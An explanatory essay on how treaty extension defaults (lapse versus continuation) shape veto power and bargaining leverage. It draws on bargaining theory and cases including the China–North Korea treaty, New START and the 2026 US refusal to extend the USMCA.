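# Reversion points and veto power in treaty extension rules

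## What happens to a treaty if its parties cannot agree to extend it?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Some treaties last a fixed number of years and others have no end date, but each has a rule for what happens to it when its parties disagree about its future. The rule may be in the treaty's text, usually in the last few articles, or it may come from the general law of treaties. It gets little attention until a deadline approaches, when it becomes important because it determines which states can block what the others want.

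If the parties to a treaty cannot agree to extend it, what happens depends on the treaty's default rule. For example, ten states might have a treaty that caps the number of long-range missiles each may keep, with a term that ends on 31 December. Nine of them want another ten years, and the tenth refuses to sign anything. If the treaty ends unless every party confirms in writing that it wants to continue, the tenth state's refusal ends it, and all ten states are free of the cap on 1 January. If a new term begins automatically unless all ten agree to stop, the same refusal has no effect, and the cap still binds the tenth state.

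The result reverses if nine states want to drop the cap and one wants to keep it. Under the first clause, the one state cannot keep the cap in place, because the other nine can let it expire by doing nothing. Under the second clause, that state can hold the other nine to the cap for another decade, provided the treaty gives them no separate right to leave.

A treaty's *reversion point*, also called its "default" or "fallback", is the situation that follows automatically if no one takes a new decision. A treaty with a *lapse default* ends on a set date unless the required parties agree to extend it. A treaty with a *continuation default* stays in force until a party withdraws or the parties jointly end it. A *required consenter* is a party whose agreement is needed for a decision and who can therefore veto it. In the example, all ten states must consent to extend the treaty under the first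 clause and to end it under the second, so each is a required consenter under both.

### Sorting the rules

Most extension rules differ in what happens if nobody acts and in whose agreement is needed to change that outcome. Two treaties that North Korea signed within a week of each other show how much the second difference matters, though it is easy to overlook.

On 6 July 1961, North Korea and the Soviet Union signed a mutual assistance treaty that ran for ten years and then for successive five-year periods, unless one side gave notice a year before a period ended ("The World and Japan" Database, 1961). Five days later, North Korea signed a similar treaty with China. Its last article keeps it in force "until the Contracting Parties agree on its amendment or termination" ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance*, 1961). Both treaties continued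 if the parties did nothing, but the Soviet Union could end its treaty alone, while China needed North Korea's agreement.

In July 1995 a Russian diplomat told Itar-Tass that the government was considering whether to renew its treaty with North Korea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow May Not Renew North Korean Treaty*. The treaty renewed automatically unless a party objected. Moscow objected that year, and the treaty expired in 1996. China's treaty with North Korea remains in force. Asked about automatic extension, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the treaty stays in effect until the two countries agree to amend or end it, according to Global Times' *China-North Korea friendship treaty 'remains in effect' all the time* (2021). Xinhua's *Xi, Kim exchange congratulations over 65th anniversary of China-DPRK Treaty of Friendship* (2026) reported that the two leaders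 congratulated each other on its anniversary in July 2026. The drafting only partly explains why the Chinese treaty has lasted, since Beijing has plainly wanted to keep it. Still, a Chinese government that wanted a lawful way out would ordinarily have needed North Korea's agreement, while Russia needed only to send a notice.

Lapse defaults differ from one another in the same way. Under article 34.7 in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ends after 16 years unless each of the three confirms that it wants another term. The rule is softer in the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006, between countries that produce tropical timber and countries that import it. That agreement ends after ten years unless its governing Council extends it by "special vote". According to the Government of Canada's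 *Accord international de 2006 sur les bois tropicaux*, a special vote requires two thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60 per cent of those cast by consumers, with at least half the voting members of each group in favour. A small member therefore cannot end the timber agreement by refusing to extend it, but a large one might be able to. Consumer members hold ten votes each and share out the rest according to their imports, so an importer with more than 40 per cent of the consumer votes would be a required consenter, although no article names it as one.

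Another type, familiar from arms control, is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has had no end date since 1995. Article X lets each party leave on three months' notice (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can change that | A real clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless all renew | The treaty ends | All parties together | US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, article 34.7 |
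| Lapse unless a majority renews | The treaty ends | A qualified majority | International Tropical Timber Agreement 2006, article 44 |
| Rollover unless a party objects | A new term begins | Any one party, by notice | Soviet–North Korean treaty 1961, article 6 |
| Continuation with individual withdrawal | The treaty continues | Any one party, for itself only | Non-Proliferation Treaty, article X.1 |
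| Continuation until all agree to end it | The treaty continues | All parties together | China–North Korea treaty 1961, article VII |

A single determined state can end a treaty whether the rule is "lapse unless all renew" or "rollover unless a party objects". The rules differ when a government fails to act because it is distracted, deadlocked at home or indifferent. Its inaction ends the treaty under the lapse rule but extends it under rollover. Rollover also requires an opponent to object openly and in writing, a year ahead in the Soviet case, and to take any blame that follows.

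Expiry can also become harder to avoid as a treaty ages. The timber agreement entered into force in December 2011, and its text allows the Council two ordinary extensions, one of five years and one of three. The five-year extension runs to 6 December 2026, according to the International Tropical Timber Council's *Matters Pertaining to Article 44 of ITTA, 2006* (2025). The United Nations' *Extension of the Agreement until 6 December 2029* (2024) records that the Council voted for the three-year extension in May 2024. After 2029, unless the members amend the agreement, the Council can extend it only until a successor they have already negotiated takes effect. A bloc that dislikes the agreement will then be able to end it by stalling talks on a replacement, without having to defeat an extension in a vote.

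### Why refusing to renew does more than leaving

When renewal needs every party's consent, one state can end the treaty for all of them by blocking it, because the expiry date applies to the treaty as a whole. By contrast, a state that withdraws from a treaty among many normally ends only its own obligations, and the others stay bound to each other. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), a study of how and why states leave their agreements, describes withdrawal as a fundamentally unilateral act, which needs no one's approval and often takes no more than a notice. The North American agreement has both rules in adjacent articles. After a withdrawal it "shall remain in force for the remaining Parties", while a failure to confirm a new term eventually ends it for all three.

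Oddly, a state can do more damage to a treaty by staying in than by withdrawing. Suppose the ten-state missile treaty has the first clause, which requires every party to confirm an extension, and also allows withdrawal on six months' notice. If the tenth state withdraws in the spring and the other nine all confirm, the treaty continues. If the tenth state stays in and withholds its confirmation, the treaty ends.

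The other nine states have some recourse. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for how states make, change and end treaties. Article 41 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change, the other parties keep their rights and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. The nine could arguably use that article to keep the cap in force among themselves, or they could write a new treaty. Either route requires a new agreement, which gives each of the nine another chance to ask for something in return. If a state instead withdraws from a multilateral treaty, the remaining parties need no new agreement. Under article 55, the treaty stays in force even if withdrawals take its membership below the number that first brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

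A treaty that legally survives a withdrawal may be worth little to the remaining parties. A missile cap, for example, does little for them once the states with the largest arsenals have left. The powers that drew up the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the world's main battle fleets, allowed for this in their exit clause. Under article XXIII, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty ran until at least the end of 1936, and any one power could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and Time wrote that the treaty would go "into limbo" on 31 December 1936. So whether a withdrawal ends a treaty only for the party that leaves or, like non-renewal, for every party depends on how the treaty is drafted. Negotiators can choose the second option where the limits make sense only if all the main powers keep them.

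When a treaty has only two parties, expiry and withdrawal have nearly the same effect, because the treaty cannot continue with one party. A recent example is New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The two governments extended it by five years in 2021, as its text allowed. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both keep to the central limits for a year after the end date. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Withdrawal by either state would have removed the same limits. The remaining differences are in timing and appearance, since a state that withdraws must act, serve out a notice period and perhaps give reasons, none of which is required to let a treaty expire.

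### When the text is silent

Some treaties have no clause on how they end. Helfer notes that the United Nations Charter has no express exit clause, and attributes this partly to Germany, Italy, Japan and others using their right to quit the League of Nations in the 1930s. The Vienna Convention provides a default rule for such treaties.

Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may withdraw from it, as the treaty provides. Either may also happen at any time if all the parties consent, after consulting any states that have agreed to be bound but for which the treaty is not yet in force. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination, denunciation (giving formal notice that one is leaving) or withdrawal. A party has no right to leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

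A treaty with no provision for ending it therefore has a strong continuation default. This is close to the rule that China and North Korea wrote out in full, under which the treaty stays in force until all parties agree to end it. A lapse default never arises by oversight, because one party has to propose an end date and the others have to accept it.

The parties can also override any default by unanimous consent, whether to end a permanent treaty or to extend an expiring one. The default matters only when they disagree. A majority cannot easily change it then, because under article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

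The law provides narrow grounds for ending a treaty in an emergency. Under article 60, a serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend or end the treaty. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent and it radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how these rules would apply to an agreement that capped the computing power used to train AI systems and had no end clause. Finke finds it hard to predict what would satisfy article 62, but suggests that one likely scenario is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. Members may well worry about this danger most, which makes it a shaky legal ground, because negotiators who discussed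 it before signing could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

Discussions of vetoes rely heavily on the phrase "status quo", which has two different meanings for treaties. It can mean the treaty now in force, or the situation without it, which was what governments compared the treaty with when they signed.

A veto protects the reversion point, which is the outcome that takes effect if the parties cannot agree. The common generalisation that vetoes protect the status quo is therefore true, in the everyday sense, only of treaties that continue until all parties agree to end them. If a treaty lapses unless all parties renew it, a veto ends the arrangement that people are living under.

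Advice that confuses the two meanings of "status quo" can hurt the government it is meant to help. Suppose an adviser tells a government that likes the missile cap to insist on unanimity, because unanimity favours states content with the status quo. If the treaty continues until all parties agree to end it, the advice is sound, since nobody can lift the cap without that government's signature. If the treaty lapses unless all parties agree to extend it, the government needs nine other signatures to keep the cap, and any one of those nine states can end it by refusing to sign.

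When a treaty lapses, its parties are in a different position from the one they were in before it took effect. During ten years under a cap, some states will have closed missile factories and let the engineers go, while others will have kept theirs ready. Rivals will have grown richer or poorer. When New START expired, the United States and Russia were in a different position from fifteen years earlier. A government that thought an expiry date harmless when it signed may find, as the date approaches, that it would lose far more from a lapse than its partners would.

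## How does the default decide who must make concessions?

A government that would lose more than its partners if a treaty lapsed has a reason to make concessions to prevent that, but whether it must make them depends on the default. Bargaining theory explains why. Fearon points out in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states can always arrange a treaty in many ways, whether it covers arms, trade, finance or the environment. They must therefore bargain over which version to adopt before they can cooperate to enforce it.

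### One side proposes and the other says yes or no

The simplest model of how a fallback affects a deal comes from local government in the United States. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law. The official wants the largest possible budget, while most voters want a more moderate one. Voters will approve any budget at least as good for them as the fallback, so the official proposes the largest one that a majority will accept.

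The same reasoning applies to two states negotiating a missile cap. Suppose strictness runs from 0, which means no cap, to 10, the tightest cap anyone has suggested. The proposer wants 10. The responder wants 4 and judges any other cap only by how far it is from 4. The proposer makes one offer, and if the responder refuses it, the fallback takes effect.

If the fallback is 0, a responder whose ideal cap is 4 will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from its ideal than 0 is. The proposer therefore gets 8. If the fallback is 6, the responder would like a looser cap but will not accept a stricter one. The proposer has no reason to offer a looser one, so the cap stays at 6.

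| Fallback | Caps the responder would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 8 |

In every row, the responder ends up exactly as well off as under the fallback, and the proposer takes any gain. A fallback that is worse for the responder therefore strengthens the proposer.

Suppose the two states already have a cap of 6 and its term is ending. If the treaty continues until both agree to change it, the fallback is 6 and nothing changes. If the treaty lapses, the fallback is 0 and the proposer can get 8. The responder thought a cap of 6 too strict and might have welcomed an end date as a chance to loosen it, but it ends up with a stricter cap of 8 because it prefers that to no cap.

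The result also depends on who writes the proposal. If the state that wants 4 makes the offer and the fallback is 0, the other state will accept 4 because it prefers a loose cap to no cap. If the fallback is 6, the other state will refuse anything below 6. So under a lapse default the cap could be 4 or 8, depending on which state proposes it, while under a continuation default it stays at 6 either way.

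Romer and Rosenthal saw a similar problem in the "sunset" bills then before Congress, which would have required it to reauthorise government programmes at least every five years in order to end wasteful ones. Going beyond their formal model, they suggested that the bills could strengthen the agencies that ran popular programmes. An agency could ask for more money if the alternative was a budget of zero, which most legislators would not accept. An end date in a treaty carries the same risk. Negotiators may include one to force a review, but it gives leverage to whoever drafts the extension if the other parties would not accept having no treaty.

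The setter model assumes a single vote and a single proposer who knows exactly what the voters want. Rosenthal, one of its creators, wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. For treaties, the least realistic assumption is that only one side can make offers, because a government that dislikes a draft can usually send back another.

### When both sides can make offers

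When both sides can make offers, the result depends on their *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets while bargaining fails. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that, under a few general conditions, two rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. If they can pay each other in money, each usually makes the same monetary profit.

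For example, suppose two business partners can earn 10 a month together and nothing during a dispute. They split the 10 equally and get 5 each. If one of them instead receives 4 a month during a dispute, agreement adds only 6 to their combined income. They split that 6 equally, so this partner gets 7 and the other gets 3.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) modelled the offers themselves, which Nash had not described. It showed that two bargainers who take turns making offers end up close to Nash's solution when they lose very little from another round of talks. The equal split also requires them to be equally patient, so a government that needs a deal before an election will tend to get less than half.

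An *outside option* is what a side gets if it chooses to leave the bargaining. Suppose the first partner has no income during the dispute but could quit and take a job paying 4. The split stays at 5 each, because nobody would believe a threat to leave a deal worth 5 for a job worth 4. If the job paid 7, the other partner would have to match it, and the first partner would get exactly 7. Under the outside option principle, the option has no effect unless it beats what a side would otherwise receive, in which case that side gets exactly the option's value.

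An income of 4 during the dispute therefore raises the partner's share from 5 to 7, while a job offer of 4 does not raise it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, apply this distinction to wage talks during a strike. The disagreement point is what the workers and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. The wages workers could earn by quitting for other jobs are an outside option.

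Economists had often treated outside options as if they were disagreement points. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this approach against the outside option principle and found that the principle predicted the results better.

The principle is less reliable if the outside option is a deal that still has to be negotiated. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) analysed a seller with two possible buyers. If one buyer values the good at 10 and the other at 6, the principle predicts a price of about 6. Abreu and Manea found that patient, rational players could end up at any price from 5 to 10 without further assumptions about how they behave after a failed round. So when a government threatens to leave a treaty for a pact with someone else, nobody can be sure how strong the threat is until the terms of the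 other pact are known.

### How the default changes the payment

If a treaty lapses by default, the governments have no treaty for as long as their talks fail, so "no treaty" is the disagreement point. If it continues by default, they keep its existing terms for as long as their talks fail. "No treaty" is then an outside option, which they get only if one of them leaves. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) model international agreements the second way in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, with the existing agreement as the starting point for any renegotiation.

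An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. States A and B have a treaty. Let vA be what A gains from the treaty compared with having none, and vB be what B gains. Let c be A's exit cost, meaning everything A would lose by withdrawing beyond the treaty itself. The two states can pay each other, and they split any surplus equally.

Under a lapse default, both get zero if they fail to agree. Renewal creates a total gain of vA + vB, and each side should end up with half of it. A already gets vA from the treaty itself, so B has to make up the difference:

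**Payment from B to A under lapse = (vB − vA) / 2**

If the result is negative, A pays B. If vA + vB is negative, the treaty is not worth renewing and both parties let it end.

Under a continuation default, both keep the existing terms if they fail to agree, so B has no reason to pay A unless A would otherwise leave. By leaving, A would get −c. B therefore pays only enough to make staying as good as leaving:

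**Payment from B to A under continuation = the larger of 0 and (−vA − c)**

Suppose first that both states gain from the treaty, with vA = 6 and vB = 10. Under a lapse default, B pays A 2. Under a continuation default, B pays nothing, because A would not give up a treaty it values at 6.

Now suppose the treaty has become a burden to A since it signed, so that vA = −2, while vB is still 10. Under lapse, B pays 6. Under continuation, B pays 2 if A can leave at no cost and 1 if A's exit cost is 1. If the exit cost is 3, B pays nothing, because A would lose 3 by leaving and only 2 by staying.

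| Gains from the treaty | Default | B pays A | A's final position | B's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 6, B 10 | Lapse | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| A 6, B 10 | Continuation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| A −2, B 10 | Lapse | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A −2, B 10 | Continuation, exit cost 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A −2, B 10 | Continuation, exit cost 1 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| A −2, B 10 | Continuation, exit cost 3 | 0 | −2 | 10 |

A lapse default helps the state that would lose least without the treaty, while a continuation default helps the state that does best under the existing terms. In the example, these states are A and B respectively, so A prefers lapse and B prefers continuation. The choice of default is worth 2 to each of them when A gains from the treaty, and between 4 and 6 when A does not.

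The formula for lapse omits the exit cost because a state that declines to renew is not withdrawing. A state deterred by the exit cost may therefore do better to wait for the treaty to expire, if it has an expiry date. Where a treaty continues until every party agrees to end it, as China's treaty with North Korea does, A has no ordinary right to leave and can expect no payment unless it is willing to break the treaty.

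Real payments may respond less to the fallback than these formulas imply. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain in a laboratory with randomly drawn disagreement payoffs. When those payoffs changed, the deals changed only about half as much as theory predicted. They could explain most of the gap by assuming that the bargainers also cared about each other's results. Governments may care less about each other's results, but the experiment is a reason to trust the direction of the payments in the table more than their size.

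The continuation figures also assume that a state that leaves cannot bargain its way back in. Suppose A gains 6 from the treaty, loses 1 by withdrawing, and then offers to return. A is then in the same position as after a lapse, so B would give it 2 to come back, leaving A 1 better off than if it had stayed. A continuation default therefore does little to protect B if A loses little by leaving and can easily return. It protects B more if A's return would need a new treaty and another round of ratification.

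### When is a refusal to renew credible?

Under lapse, B pays A even though the treaty is worth 6 to A. This may seem odd, because A would hurt itself by refusing to renew.

Suppose that plain renewal is the only offer, so A must either accept another term under the existing conditions or let the treaty end. A gets 6 if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. A can threaten to refuse, but B has no reason to believe it, so A will renew without being paid. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein call such a threat "mere bombast" unless the side making it would be better off carrying it out.

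A state that would lose 2 from plain renewal is in a stronger position because it is better off refusing, so B must improve the terms or lose the treaty. Under a lapse default, a state can always veto, but its threat to do so is believable only if it prefers no treaty to the current offer.

A state that gains from the treaty can still be paid if it can reopen the terms. It might respond to B's offer of plain renewal by offering to renew for a payment of 4. B must then accept, make another offer, or let the deadline come closer.

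If B could make the last offer before the deadline, it could demand almost 6 from A, and A would still gain by accepting. If A could make the last offer, it could demand almost 10 from B. The equal split is midway between these two extremes, with B paying A 2. When A would lose 2 from the treaty, B would have to pay between 2 and 10, and the midpoint is 6.

The two governments therefore have opposite interests in how to run the talks. B should try to limit them to a yes-or-no decision on the existing text, while A should try to make renewal part of a wider review that starts early enough for several rounds of offers.

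A can also try to change how refusing compares with signing. For instance, its president might promise voters never to sign the old text again. Signing would then hurt the president politically, and if that harm outweighed the treaty's value to the president, the threat to refuse would become believable. Much of bargaining consists of moves like this. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes adversaries who watch and interpret each other, each considering what expectations its own actions will create. Binding commitments are hard to make, though, and a president who has broken other promises may not be believed.

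### Bluffing and incomplete information

So far A and B have known each other's gains. In practice, B may not know whether the treaty makes A better off by 6 or worse off by 2, and A has a reason to hide the answer. When A gains from the treaty, it gets no payment if B offers only plain renewal, but it gets at least 2 if it can convince B that it loses from the treaty.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied a proposer who can make repeated offers but does not know what the responder wants. They point out that the responder has an incentive to reject offers it prefers to the status quo to get better ones.

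They also found that the proposer can sometimes reverse this. In the missile case, a proposer that wants a strict cap could first offer a very loose one. A responder that wants only a loose cap would accept, but one that wants a fairly strict cap would refuse, revealing that it prefers a strict cap to none. The proposer could then hold out for strict terms.

Threats to let a deal collapse often fail, and Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, offers an explanation based on repeated bargaining. A government that gives in to such a threat shows that it is weak and can expect worse offers next time, so it has a reason to hold firm even when giving in would leave it better off this time. This suggests that A will find it harder to win a payment if the treaty comes up for renewal every few years, because B's payment would invite new demands at the next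 renewal. In Hwang's model, the side that receives the offers can also protect itself by setting a precondition and refusing to consider anything worse. B could do this by announcing that it will discuss only plain renewal.

A deal can also fail because one side cannot tell whether it is good. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model a proposer who privately knows which policies are possible and a responder who often cannot judge the one on offer. The responder worries that the proposer has picked a policy that benefits only himself. In one example, the proposer has eight possible policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time, but the responder accepts only about 34 per cent of proposals.

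Historical examples include the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and the British Parliament's three rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal. One suspicion about the Brexit deal was that, by default, Britain would have had no right to leave one of its arrangements unilaterally.

This kind of distrust should matter less for plain renewal, because both governments know from experience what the terms are worth. It matters more when one of them proposes a long new draft. A mistake also does more harm under lapse. If A and B gain 6 and 10 from their treaty and a bluff goes wrong, they lose the total gain of 16 under lapse but keep it under continuation.

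### If states cannot pay each other, or many must agree

The formulas assume that B can compensate A. Governments sometimes do this with money, but more often with market access, technology or a concession in another negotiation. If B has nothing that A wants, the treaty can end even though the two states together would gain from keeping it. For example, when A loses 2 and B gains 10, A refuses to renew under lapse, and the two states forgo a joint gain of 8. Under continuation, A leaves if its exit cost is 0 or 1 and stays if it is 3. When A gains 6, it accepts plain renewal under lapse and stays under continuation, so the default makes no difference.

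States can also compensate a partner by changing the treaty itself, but this tends to be wasteful. Nash gave an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, can barter their belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill hands over four things, including a ball worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has no better way to compensate Jack for what he receives. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If those values were amounts of money and the two could use cash, Bill would keep the ball and each would gain 9. Similarly, a state might give up an inspection right it values highly to satisfy a treaty partner that finds inspections only a minor nuisance.

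If all states must agree, a reluctant one can ask for more. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) show in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* that when several players must agree unanimously and talks may break down, each can expect to get its own disagreement value plus an equal share of the surplus. Under a treaty that lapses unless all parties renew it, each party therefore ends up with the average gain from renewal, and those that would gain more than the average compensate those that would gain less.

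Suppose nine of the ten states in the missile treaty gain 10 each from it, and the tenth gains 2. The total is 92 and the average is 9.2, so the tenth state receives 7.2 and each of the others pays 0.8. If the tenth state had only one partner, which gained 10, it would receive 4. Under a continuation default with individual withdrawal, the tenth state would receive nothing in either case, because it would rather stay than leave.

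This calculation is less certain than the one for two states. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a three-player game in which any division can be a stable outcome if the players are patient enough. To get a single answer, Miller and colleagues had to assume that each player follows the same strategy in every round, whatever has happened before.

They also tested their predictions in an experiment in which three people divided 100 tokens, with a one in three chance that talks would end after any failed proposal. Under unanimity, the player with the most to fall back on got the largest payoff, as predicted, but proposals failed very often, which the theory did not predict. In another experiment, reported in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg found that people reject more offers when everyone must agree than when a majority is enough, which leads to more costly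 delay. Such delay does the most harm under a lapse default, where the parties can run out of time and lose a treaty they all wanted to keep.

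## What did the United States gain by refusing to renew the North American trade agreement?

On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to extend the USMCA, its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which keeps most trade among the three countries free of tariffs. Canada and Mexico both wanted to extend it, but all three countries must agree, so it will end on 1 July 2036 unless the United States changes its mind.

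By early December 2026, the refusal had given the United States the right to annual reviews and an earlier end date than renewal would have set. It had not changed the agreement's text. Mexico had made trade concessions, but mainly hoping for relief from US tariffs, which the United States could have imposed even if the agreement had no expiry clause.

### From a five-year sunset to a 16-year term

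The USMCA replaced the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had no end date. President Trump's first administration began renegotiating NAFTA in 2017 and proposed a "sunset clause", under which the president would decide after five years whether to continue the new agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) quotes a US trade official who argued that "it takes a fair amount of political pressure" to get countries to work on such agreements. Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, argued that periodic reviews would also give Congress more oversight than it had over "eternal" agreements.

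Canada and Mexico objected that the proposed five-year sunset would make investment too uncertain. A company that builds a car factory expects to use it for decades, but under the sunset it would have known little about the tariffs its cars would face. Much of the US business community also opposed the idea, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026). The three governments settled on a 16-year term with a review after six years, which no earlier US free trade agreement had included.

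### How article 34.7 works

The clause has five steps:

1. The agreement took effect on 1 July 2020 and runs for 16 years, to 1 July 2036.
2. On the sixth anniversary, 1 July 2026, the three trade ministers review it. A government that wants changes must send its recommendations at least a month earlier.
3. A government that wants another 16 years confirms this in writing through its president or prime minister. If all three confirm, the extension is automatic and the next review takes place within six years.
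4. If any government does not confirm, the ministers must hold a review every year. The three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time by confirming in writing.
5. If the three never all confirm, the agreement ends on 1 July 2036.

An extension in July 2026 would have moved the end date to 2042, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). If every six-year review succeeded, the agreement would always have at least ten years left. A refusal leaves the end date unchanged, but tariffs and other trade rules stay as they are for another decade.

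Article 34.6 also lets any party withdraw on six months' notice. If the United States gave notice in December 2026, it could be out by June 2027, nine years before the agreement expires. Withdrawal is harder domestically than blocking an extension, though. A president can block an extension just by withholding a written confirmation, but during the NAFTA talks, legal observers disagreed over whether a president could leave a trade agreement without Congress, according to a Congressional Research Service report on those negotiations.

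### The refusal and the talks that followed

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had signalled the decision in December 2025, when he told Congress that the agreement's shortcomings meant a "rubberstamp" was not in the national interest, according to the Congressional Research Service. His complaints about Canada covered dairy, digital services and provincial bans on American alcohol, and those about Mexico covered agriculture, labour and energy. He also wanted to revise the rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America to cross the borders duty-free. In June 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that the United States had raised about 30 issues with Canada and almost 60 with Mexico, Global News reported.

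The ministers met by video on 1 July. Greer announced that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form" and would keep talking to both countries about the agreement's shortcomings and US trade deficits with them, according to Mexico News Daily's *US tells Mexico it will not renew the USMCA trade agreement* (2026). Mexico and Canada each confirmed that they supported renewing it for another 16 years. *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), an account of the meeting by the law firm White & Case, notes that Canada's trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, wanted further talks to deal with US tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and lumber.

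The United States has since negotiated with its two partners separately. Its talks with Mexico began in late May, before the refusal, and continued through the summer and autumn. *Mexico Seeks Lower US Steel Tariff, Weighs China Levies* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in July Mexico was considering the tariffs on Chinese steel that Washington favoured, while asking the United States to cut its own 50 per cent steel tariff towards 10 per cent.

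Canada offered less, and in mid-July Greer said talks with Canada had not yet produced the concessions Trump had asked for (Forbes México, *EU dice que avanza en negociaciones comerciales con México pero no logra*, 2026). Canada walked away from formal trade talks in August. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that Carney said Washington had tried to limit Canada's freedom to make trade deals with other countries, threatened protections for its language and culture, and insisted on steep vehicle tariffs. Greer disputed parts of this account.

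The same month, the United States imposed 50 per cent tariffs on some Canadian products, which it said would offset Canadian discrimination against American commerce. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that these tariffs covered about US$20 billion of goods. Legis1 (2026) reported that Canada retaliated with a tariff on $20 billion of American goods from 8 September.

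On 23 October Trump said that the United States was very close to a tariff deal with Mexico, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, agreed, according to The Rio Times' *Trump Says Mexico Tariff Deal Near, 23 Oct* (2026). A week earlier, El Imparcial's *Howard Lutnick frena acuerdo arancelario entre México y EEUU al rechazar reducir* (2026) had reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was holding up a deal by refusing to lower the tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium.

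The latest reports date from 3 December. Greer said that the G20 summit in Florida later that month could be an opportunity for the three countries to reach an interim agreement, although technical work might remain, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026). An AI-generated report on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *美墨贸易官员举行会谈，寻求敲定临时贸易协议具体细节* (2026), lists two recent Mexican concessions: a new system for screening foreign investment in sensitive industries, and closer monitoring of steel and aluminium imports. According to the same report, an interim deal with Mexico could prepare the way for talks on the future of the USMCA itself.

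### How much pressure does a distant deadline create?

Supporters of the clause expect the threat of expiry to push the other governments to negotiate. In August the America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank aligned with Trump, predicted that the review would end either in substantive revisions or in an impasse that would begin "the road to a sunset".

A deadline in 2036 can already affect investment. Suppose a carmaker is choosing between Mexico and Texas for a factory that will open in 2028 and run for 20 years. The agreement guarantees its terms for only the first eight. If most of the cars are for American buyers, Texas is the safer choice. Mexico could therefore lose factories long before the agreement expires, and some of them might go to the United States. If so, each year without an extension hurts Mexico more than the United States, which gives Mexico a reason to settle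 early. Industry groups and other experts warned before the July review that years of annual reviews could make business and investment less secure, according to Narcity's *Canada sends letter to U.S., Mexico calling for renewal of trade agreement*.

On the other hand, the three countries keep their existing terms for ten years if they fail to agree. Until 2036 the clause therefore works much like a continuation default, and the loss of the treaty is a distant prospect. People and governments usually give less weight to distant losses than to immediate ones. If a government discounts the future at a rate *r* a year and the agreement ends in *t* years, the loss counts for this fraction of what it would count if the agreement ended today:

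**Weight of the loss = 1 / (1 + r)^t**

The table applies the formula to different American moves, assuming that losing the agreement would cost the same amount every year from then on.

| American move | Time until the agreement ends for the United States | Weight of the loss at 5% a year | Weight of the loss at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal notice | 6 months | 98% | 95% |
| Refusal at a review in 2035 | 1 year | 95% | 91% |
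| Refusal at a review in 2031 | 5 years | 78% | 62% |
| Refusal in July 2026 | 10 years | 61% | 39% |

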